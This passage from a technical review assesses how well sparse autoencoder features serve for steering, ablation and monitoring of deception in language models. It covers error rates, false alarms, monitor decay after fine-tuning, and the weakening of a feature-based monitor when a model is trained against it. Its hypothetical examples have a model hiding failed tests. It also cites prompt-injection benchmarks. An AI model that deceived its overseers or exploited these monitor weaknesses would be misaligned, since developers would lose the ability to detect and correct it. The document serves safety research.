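The lack of a match for 76 concepts is hard to interpret, since the dictionary may lack features for them or eight prompts may be too few to find their directions. One feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This may be a fault of the dictionary or of the estimated directions.

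### Features that detect and features that steer

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, scoring methods on detection and steering for the same concepts. It uses 500 concepts per layer, taken from published labels of Gemma Scope features, for two layers each of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote examples with and without it. The detection test included near misses that use a related word in a different sense.

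In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

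| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, which Bal used to estimate directions in GPT-2, beat SAE features on both tasks. Choosing the SAE feature that detected the concept best, instead of the one with the matching label, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature.

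*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes poor steering results to the choice of features. Some features mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both strongly. Input features are common in early layers and output features in late ones. For example, one feature in an early layer of Gemma fires on the word "primary". Steering with it did nothing until the strength was so high that the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a late-layer feature that makes the word "hair" more likely, but doesn't fire on it, led the model to write coherent sentences about hair.

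Arad and colleagues find output features with a single run of the model. They amplify a feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words its decoder direction favours become more likely. When they kept only features that scored at least 0.1 on this test, steering in Gemma-2 9B scored 0.546 and 0.470 on the two AxBench layers, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But Arad and colleagues' own scores without filtering were already 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter raised them by factors of only 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the test, while the competing methods' averages cover all 500.

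Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer another partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They used human labels to choose features, looking for ones whose firing predicts the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their Stack Exchange posts. They also applied the output test of Arad and colleagues and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting remained better. Part of the gain probably comes from simpler concepts, since prompting also did better on them.

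Removing the output test from the procedure made only a modest difference, so Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered fairly well even when chosen for detection alone. This surprised them, and it is contrary to what AxBench would suggest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by contrast, reports a small study in which steering with features associated with reasoning barely changed benchmark results. Evidently only some features that detect well also steer well, so a developer has to test whether theirs do.

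### Why watching can't replace intervening

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why what a feature detects is such weak evidence of its effects. In one of their examples, two numbers in the activation vector, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every ordinary input, and the output depends only on x₂. The output is high whenever x₁ is high, so a regression on x₁ predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But if a researcher raises x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, the output doesn't change. Testing on more ordinary text wouldn't reveal the error, because x₁ and x₂ are equal on all of it.

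Guo and colleagues prove a general version. If an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which they don't vary in the observed data, those data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Researchers who have access to the model's weights can get the missing information from the gradient, which describes how the output F responds to a tiny change in each activation. The estimated effect of changing the activation vector H by Δ is the average over prompts of their dot product:

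$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

One backward pass per prompt is enough to compute this for many features. Guo and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly on tasks such as naming a country's capital. When ablating a feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases. Predictions based on how activations correlate with the output were right in 17–35%. These figures are so low partly because the correlational method used activations only at the last token. It therefore predicted no effect for any feature that fires only earlier, and a prediction of no effect counted as wrong.

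The gradient is reliable only for small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half in most cases. Their tasks each have one short answer, whose probability can serve as F. Deception spread over a long reply has no such obvious target, so a developer would have to choose one, such as the probability of a particular false sentence. The gradient is useful for choosing which features to test, but developers still need to run the full intervention on them.

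### What to compare steering with

A steering result needs at least a random control, because almost any large enough intervention changes a model's output. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* shows how much the conclusion can depend on the choice of controls. It studies AION-1, which estimates properties of galaxies from images and from a mask that marks where survey software has detected an object. Moving the mask by 25 pixels makes the brightness estimate collapse, even though the image is unchanged.

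The author, Ihor Kendiukhov, tried to repair the estimate by adding a vector to the model's internal state. He trained 15 SAEs with different sizes, sparsities and seeds. For each SAE, he built a vector from the features that fired much more under a correct mask than under a displaced one. He scaled all the vectors to the same length and measured how much of the lost brightness each one restored.

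| Source of the vector | Lost brightness recovered |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13% |
| Features from the 15 SAEs | 26–75%, median 52% |
| Difference in means | 64% |
| Principal components (directions in which activations vary most) | 68–73% |

All 15 SAEs beat the random direction, so their features account for some of the effect. But 13 of them did worse than difference in means, which requires no dictionary. That baseline is demanding because it comes directly from the contrast between correct and displaced masks that the test is meant to undo. The result undermines the claim that the dictionary provides an especially good way to control the model, though it doesn't refute the claim that the features influence the model.

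The strength matters just as much. In a separate experiment on the same model, doubling the strength raised recovery from 46% to 89% for the difference-in-means direction, but also from 5% to 66% for the random direction. Anyone who reported only the highest recovery would have credited the difference-in-means direction with an effect that was mostly not specific to that direction.

Three SAEs that differed only in their seed recovered 63%, 64% and 46%. This spread is larger than the gap between the median SAE and difference in means, so Kendiukhov argues that testing a single seed gives little evidence about SAEs in general. Reconstruction quality didn't predict which SAE would steer well either. The SAE that steered best was less accurate than average at reconstructing activations, and only about a tenth of its features were alive. These results cover one effect in one galaxy model, and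 each vector combined several features, so results for single features in a language model could differ.

Ablation needs controls too, since removing a highly active feature may affect behaviour more than removing a random one simply because it changes the activations more. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) therefore compares each feature with three others of similar average activation. It also subtracts only the feature's own contribution, whereas an earlier version of the test erased everything along the feature's direction. If the activation vector has a component of 3 along that direction, and the feature contributes 2 of it, erasing the direction also removes the 1 that came from elsewhere.

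### Testing a thousand features at once

Features can pass ablation tests by chance, just as they can match across seeds by chance. If a developer ablates 1,000 features that have no effect and accepts each one that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) points out that the usual ways to validate features don't correct for this. One remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted features that are false positives.

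*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) uses e-values to test whether a model's behaviour depends on a feature. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the feature has no effect. In that case, a score of 20 or more has a probability of at most 5%, because a higher probability would push the average above 1.

A simplified version works like a series of bets. A researcher starts with one point and runs each prompt twice, once with the candidate feature ablated and once with a matched control feature ablated. Each time, the researcher bets half of the points that ablating the candidate will do more damage, so the total is multiplied by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. If the candidate is no more important than the control, wins and losses are equally likely, and the total isn't expected to grow because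 the two factors average 1. If the researcher wins 90% of the bets, the total typically passes 2,000 after about 26 prompts.

The test is "anytime-valid", meaning the researcher can check the total after every prompt and stop once it is high enough, without raising the false-positive rate. With ordinary significance tests, repeated checking makes false positives more likely.

To choose among many features, Khera uses the e-BH rule, the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks all K candidates by their e-values and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th highest e-value satisfies

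$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha\,k}$$

and α is the permitted false discovery rate. With 1,000 candidates, a rate of 5% and 10 accepted features, each needs an e-value of at least 1,000 / (0.05 × 10) = 2,000. A single accepted feature would need 20,000. An e-value of 20 is good evidence for one feature that somebody chose in advance, but it means little for the best of 1,000. The rule remains valid when the e-values depend on each other, as they usually do for features that fire on the same text.

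Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs on an artificial task with known answers. In GPT-2, it tested 89 candidate features on sentences where the model must work out who receives something, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It accepted six, so each had an e-value of at least about 297. Published interpretations of five of the six fit the task. A competing method, which compares features with artificial copies, accepted none on the same data.

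An accepted feature has an effect, but that effect may be small or nonspecific. The other 83 may also have effects that the test would have needed more prompts to detect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for the size of an effect, which remain valid even when researchers check the results as they come in. On a GPT-2 circuit, these intervals showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

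### How ablation can mislead

Even with good controls, ablating a feature the model uses may not change its behaviour, because the model may have a backup. Suppose features A and B are both active, and either is enough to make the model cover up a mistake. Ablating only one changes nothing because the other remains, so both get an ablation specificity of 0, although ablating them together stops the model from covering up mistakes. Testing pairs would reveal this, but 1,000 candidates form 499,500 pairs. If the backup is a later part of the model that takes over only after an ablation, even testing every pair of features in the layer under test may not reveal it.

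Ablation can also exaggerate a feature's role by putting the model in a state that never occurs naturally. If a feature's activation is between 8 and 12 on every token, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input they have never received, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Researchers can instead set the feature to its average value, or copy its value from a similar prompt on which the model is honest. Both replacements keep the feature in its usual range, although its combination with the other active features may still be unusual.

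It is hard to measure how unusual an edited state is. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the directions in which activations varied across comparable prompts. But each group had at most 11 prompts, which can cover at most 10 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. A larger sample would probably cover much of the vector. A more practical check is to repeat the intervention with the feature set to zero, to its average and to a copied value. If deception falls only when the feature is set to zero, the unusual state is a likely explanation.

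Finally, an ablation result applies only to the settings researchers tested. If ablating a feature stops a model from covering up failed tests in coding tasks, the model may still use other features to hide a conflict of interest in a negotiation. It may also switch from false statements to misleading omissions, which would look like success if researchers counted only false statements. To show that the model can't deceive without the feature, a developer would have to rule out every other way it could deceive, and successful ablations on coding tasks can't do that, however many there are.

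## Is the feature a good enough monitor, and does it stay one?

A monitor doesn't have to cause what it detects, so a feature that fails every ablation test can still be a good monitor. To support a monitoring claim, the developer instead has to fix a threshold and measure how often the feature misses deception and how often it raises false alarms, on data like what the model will handle in deployment. The feature should also have some advantage over simpler detectors, since otherwise the developer could use one of those.

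### How many tests an error rate needs

Suppose the "deception" feature fires on all 100 deceptive replies in a test. A feature that misses 3% of such replies would still pass this test about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is about 3%. With no misses in n replies, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 deceptive replies. These replies also have to be independent, because 3,000 rewordings of ten scenarios are worth little more than ten tests.

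The same arithmetic limits what a developer can claim about false alarms. Xueping Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies it to the choice of a threshold. The most cautious option is to set the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. To be 95% confident that this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, the developer needs

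$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 59 cases for a rate of 5%, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. In one of Gao's experiments, a probe monitoring an AI agent that operated business software in a web browser had an AUROC of 0.87, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. No threshold could meet the requirement even for a 10% false-alarm rate, so Gao reported no error rates.

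A feature can have a high AUROC but no usable threshold. If 8% of honest replies score higher than every deceptive reply and the other 92% score lower than all of them, the AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of honest replies misses every deceptive reply.

Gao found something similar on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads text containing a planted instruction and may carry it out. A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. The results differ partly because each case consisted of ten attempts, and Gao counted an alarm on any harmless attempt as a false alarm for the whole case, which raised the threshold. False alarms also add up over the steps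 of a long task, as they do over the tokens of a long reply.

A threshold can also fail because the test data differ from the data used to set it. Another probe on AgentDojo had a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the actual rate was 18.7%. Gao calculates that there would be about a 0.2% chance of this many false alarms if both datasets came from the same distribution. An average false-alarm rate can also hide a higher rate in some types of cases. A text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all harmless cases but in 14% of those involving Slack.

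### Why most alarms may be false

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. The table shows how many alarms a feature would raise over a billion replies if it detected 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly fired on 0.1% of honest ones.

| Deceptive replies | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990,000 | 999,000 | 50% |
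| 1 in 100,000 | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |

If one reply in a million is deceptive, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million, and showing this would take around three million honest replies with no false alarms.

The monitor is still useful because it narrows a billion replies down to a million. A second detector could then check the flagged replies. If it recognised 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, 891 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms would remain, so 8% of the remaining replies would be real cases. This assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, which is doubtful if both react to talk of lying.

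Published error rates for deception are not yet at the level in the table. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one reply in a million were deceptive, only about one in 10,000 of the probe's alarms would be real.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

The main alternative to a feature is a probe trained directly on the activations. A probe needs labelled examples, but so does measuring a feature's error rates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used Gemma-2 9B for the main experiments and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

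For each task, the SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

They measured whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's available methods improved the final result, assuming the researcher tries several methods, keeps the one with the best validation score and then uses it on new data. They chose this over counting which method won most often because trying many SAEs and reporting the best would favour SAEs by luck. For noisy labels and shifted inputs, where validation scores are misleading, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

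| Setting | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Enough balanced data, up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in the average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
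| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks with, for example, translated text or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

Scarce data matters most for deception, because real examples are hard to collect. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help when data is scarce, since a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw activation values. They also let the SAE method combine at least 16 features, which gave it more flexibility than monitoring a single feature would.

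One of the shifted tasks shows how a feature can fail in a way that testing only in English would not have revealed. A feature for mentions of living rooms recognised the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On a French translation of the text, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE features on a biology-related task. They used each feature's highest activation over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest activation, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens using learned weights. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring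 pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared after a serious search for a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained detectors for harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on other datasets, which included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests about harmful text, such as putting it in capital letters. A linear probe on the raw activations scored an AUROC of about 0.999 on this test. Single SAE features couldn't fit even the training data well. Combinations of about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data.

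The first SAEs were not trained on the model's own chat replies, which might have put them at a disadvantage. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on new data, so some of the missing information was in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. After these and other negative results, the team made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

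Harmful intent in a prompt is probably easier to detect than the model's own deception, so the near-perfect score may not hold for deception. But Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception. On present evidence, a developer with enough examples to validate a deception feature should expect a probe trained on similar examples to do at least as well.

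### What happened to probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google now uses in its commercial models. The probes are built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the user's input. They don't detect deception by the model, but the study shows how realistic conditions affect error rates.

The researchers set each probe's threshold on validation data, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. Then they tested the probes on different data. The table compares four of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to classify the same prompts.

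| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
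| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

An attention probe is a small network that takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that depend on the activations. On short prompts, it made about as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long prompts. These prompts surrounded a harmful request with computer code and could contain up to about a million tokens. In a plain average, a 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 18,000, so its signal almost disappears, and the attention probe's weights evidently didn't prevent this.

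Taking the highest value instead of an average causes the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Two probes that used the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 44% and 82% of ordinary long prompts. The rolling-window probe is a compromise that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It handled long prompts well after training only on short ones, whereas training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

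Anyone who scores a reply by a feature's highest activation faces the same trade-off. A threshold chosen on 500-token replies may be useless for a 500,000-token conversation.

The rolling-window probe still missed 42% of the attacks in one set of disguised requests, so its low error rates on ordinary attacks are weak evidence of how well it would detect determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either detector had alone, though the error bars are wide. A feature that adds little on its own could still be useful in such a combination if it catches cases that the other detectors miss.

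### Finding problems that nobody has labelled

A probe can only detect something a researcher has already thought of. SAE training doesn't need labels, so its features might reveal a problem nobody expected. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs on these grounds. It accepts that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts and argues that the negative results all concern known concepts. Its examples of better uses include finding unexpected biases in a model's outputs.

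There is some evidence that SAE features can reveal flaws in a dataset. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, while the harmless set also included questions. The researchers removed such differences before comparing the detectors, which probably improved the linear probe too. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much SAEs helped by revealing the flaw.

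Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that a feature that fires on punctuation separated human from AI-written text fairly well in one dataset, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They also found that a feature for bad grammar disagreed with many of the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models also disagreed with the labels, in 25% of a sample of 1,000. On sentences with wrong labels, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression, presumably because a single feature has little capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes.

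But ordinary probes led to the same two discoveries. For the AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probe on a large collection of text and again found that it was most active on punctuation. SAEs still have a practical advantage, since public websites already list labels for many features. They also break a difference between two datasets into many features, whereas a probe gives only one direction.

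Seth and Sankarapu cite evidence more directly related to safety, from a blind exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to the data. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of SAEs, because the teams differed in more than their tools and semantic search was also a good baseline.

If a feature helps a developer discover an unexpected form of deception, the developer can collect examples and train a probe to detect it. But the feature's role in the discovery isn't evidence that it is the best detector for that deception.

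### When the dictionary or the model changes

Error rates apply to the dictionary and model on which the developer measured them. Retraining the dictionary gives every feature a new encoder, so the old threshold no longer has a clear meaning. A new feature with almost the same direction isn't a safe replacement, because some nearly perfect matches in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* never fired on their concept.

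Changes to the language model are harder to notice, because the monitor itself stays the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. It then applied the probes, unchanged, to updated versions of both models, making 2,520 comparisons across different layers and training samples.

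| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights with less precision) | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

The drop in AUROC also depended on the concept. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for private information but only 8% for requests to refuse.

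A small fall in AUROC can accompany a serious loss of detection at the thresholds that matter. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. For high-stakes situations, the corresponding median falls were 0.014 and about 12 percentage points.

Probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information usually remained in the model. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels by realigning the activations, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair in a targeted test. But a developer has to notice the problem first, and Duan recommends checking monitors after every fine-tuning by default.

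SAE features may be even more sensitive to fine-tuning than probes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and ran the original SAEs on the resulting models. The raw activations before and after fine-tuning had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer tested. For the feature activations, the similarity was 0.87 in an early layer and 0.56 in a late one after training on logical inference, the task that changed them most. After training the model to refuse harmful requests, it was 0.71 in the late layer.

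At a cosine similarity of 0.96, an activation vector that keeps a length of 100 can gain a component of 28 perpendicular to its old direction. That change could easily switch a feature on or off if the feature needs a dot product of 5 to fire. Chopra didn't compare the changes with those from random disturbances of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the effect is specific to fine-tuning. Chopra also didn't test whether labelled features still detected their concepts.

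Other results suggest that much of a dictionary can survive fine-tuning. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies Dream-7B, a language model that doesn't generate text strictly from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest of the six layers tested. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of features. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning the image model CLIP changed the basis of its representation. Penalizing changes to the original activations limited this shift, but individual features could still change.

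Pruning a model, which means removing some of its weights, can also stop features from activating. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that removing half the weights of Gemma 3 1B raised the share of variance the original SAE failed to explain from 1.1% to 2.4% with one method and to 7.7% with another. With the second method, the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Someone monitoring a few of these features might see fewer alarms and conclude that the model had become safer.

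An average over a whole dictionary doesn't show whether one particular feature still works. Even if fine-tuning changes only 2% of the features, the deception feature may be among them. A developer who kept the positives and near misses from the original test can check the feature by generating new replies to the same prompts with the fine-tuned model, labelling them and measuring the error rates again. The old replies aren't enough when the claim is about the model's own deception, because the fine-tuned model may deceive in different situations or in a different way.

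### When the feature becomes a training target

A developer who trusts a deception feature may be tempted to train the model to keep it inactive. This makes the feature less reliable evidence, because training can lower the reading either by making the model deceive less or by weakening the link between deception and the feature.

Suppose the feature is inactive on 95% of honest replies and 5% of deceptive ones before this training. Inactivity then multiplies the odds that a reply is honest by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If the feature is inactive on 99% of both kinds after training, the factor is 1, and inactivity is no longer evidence of honesty. The developer would see the feature fire less often and could easily mistake this for success.

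The training may instead have made the model more honest. But the developer can't confirm this from the earlier error rates, because they were measured before the model was trained against the feature. The developer needs deceptive replies from the trained model and a way to recognise them without using the feature. If the training worked, such replies will be rare, so it will be hard to collect enough of them to bound the miss rate.

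Duan's results suggest that a monitor can lose accuracy even when it plays no part in training. Fine-tuning the models to remove private information from text did the most damage to the probes for private information, although nobody had trained the models against those probes. But safety fine-tuning left the probes for requests the models should refuse mostly intact. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* suggests that optimisation pressure leaves at least as much room as ordinary training for features that match a concept's direction but never fire.

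Choosing between models has a similar but milder effect. If a developer trains 50 versions and releases the one with the lowest deception reading, that reading will probably be too optimistic, just as the best of 50 noisy test scores usually is. Keeping another monitor out of both training and selection helps if it doesn't depend on the same signal. A second feature with nearly the same direction and encoder would probably change with the first, so their agreement would add little evidence.

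## What more does a claim about a circuit need?

A circuit claim, unlike a monitoring claim, depends on what features do inside the model and how they act on each other. It can be wrong about any feature or connection, and even if it is right about all of them, the circuit may explain only a small part of the behaviour.

### Nodes, edges and errors

A circuit is usually drawn as a graph. In early circuits for language models, the nodes were large components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used SAE features instead, because people can label them. An edge between two features is an estimate of how much one influences the other.

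To find the important features, Marks and colleagues compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They choose a score m, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a feature a is how much m changes when the model reads the first prompt but the feature takes the value it has on the second:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

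They estimate these effects from gradients and keep the features and edges whose effects exceed a threshold.

The dictionary never reconstructs the activations exactly, so each graph also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the features leave out. Researchers can measure the influence of these nodes but can't interpret them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines an edge as the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. The table shows an invented example of the input to a coding model's "deception" feature when the model is about to claim that its tests passed.

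| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tests failed" | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| "user expects good news" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error node | | | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **4.0** |

A quarter of the input is unexplained. If something else also causes the model to deceive, and the dictionary has no feature for it, that cause is hidden in the error node.

A wrong label also undermines every claim that involves the feature. If the "deception" feature responds to any talk of lying, the numbers in the table may all be correct, but they don't explain why the model deceives. Unstable features cause a similar problem. If a circuit has ten features, and each independently has a 90% chance of reappearing when the dictionary is retrained, all ten will reappear only about 35% of the time.

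### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's score remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Marks and colleagues define it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where m(M) is the score of the full model, m(C) that of the circuit alone, and m(∅) the score with everything ablated. If the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.3 and the fully ablated model 0.2, faithfulness is 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75.

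To test completeness, researchers ablate the circuit, keep everything else and apply the same formula. The result should be near 0. If the rest of the model scores 1.6, the result is 1.4 / 2.8 = 0.5, so half of the performance survives without the circuit. The two results don't have to add up to 1, because the circuit and the rest of the model may be able to do the same job.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Without a minimality requirement, the full model would count as a perfect circuit for everything it does.

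All these results depend on what replaces the ablated parts. In the example, the full model always scores 3.0:

| Replacement | Everything ablated | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value across the dataset | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| Zero | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Value from a prompt with the opposite answer | −3.0 | 2.3 | 0.88 |

Setting values to zero puts the model in an unusual state, in which this circuit works less well. Replacing values with those from the opposite prompt gives the circuit the same score as replacing them with averages, but its faithfulness is higher because the baseline is lower. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report their ablation method. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness measures are very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in that method.

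Marks and colleagues replaced values with averages to study how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found that fewer than 100 nodes could explain most of the performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the circuit they describe in most detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. They had set a high threshold to keep the number of labels manageable. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream (the running state to which each layer adds its output) severely disrupted the model, so the part that nobody can interpret was essential. Ablating just a few features was also enough to eliminate the model's performance on the task, so a small circuit can be necessary for a behaviour but far from sufficient for it.

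### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. Their circuits consist of attention heads and other large components, not SAE features.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should be unrelated to those of the full model.
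- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into small models and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
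| Induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects (working out who receives something) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than (completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2, and the other discovered ones come from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

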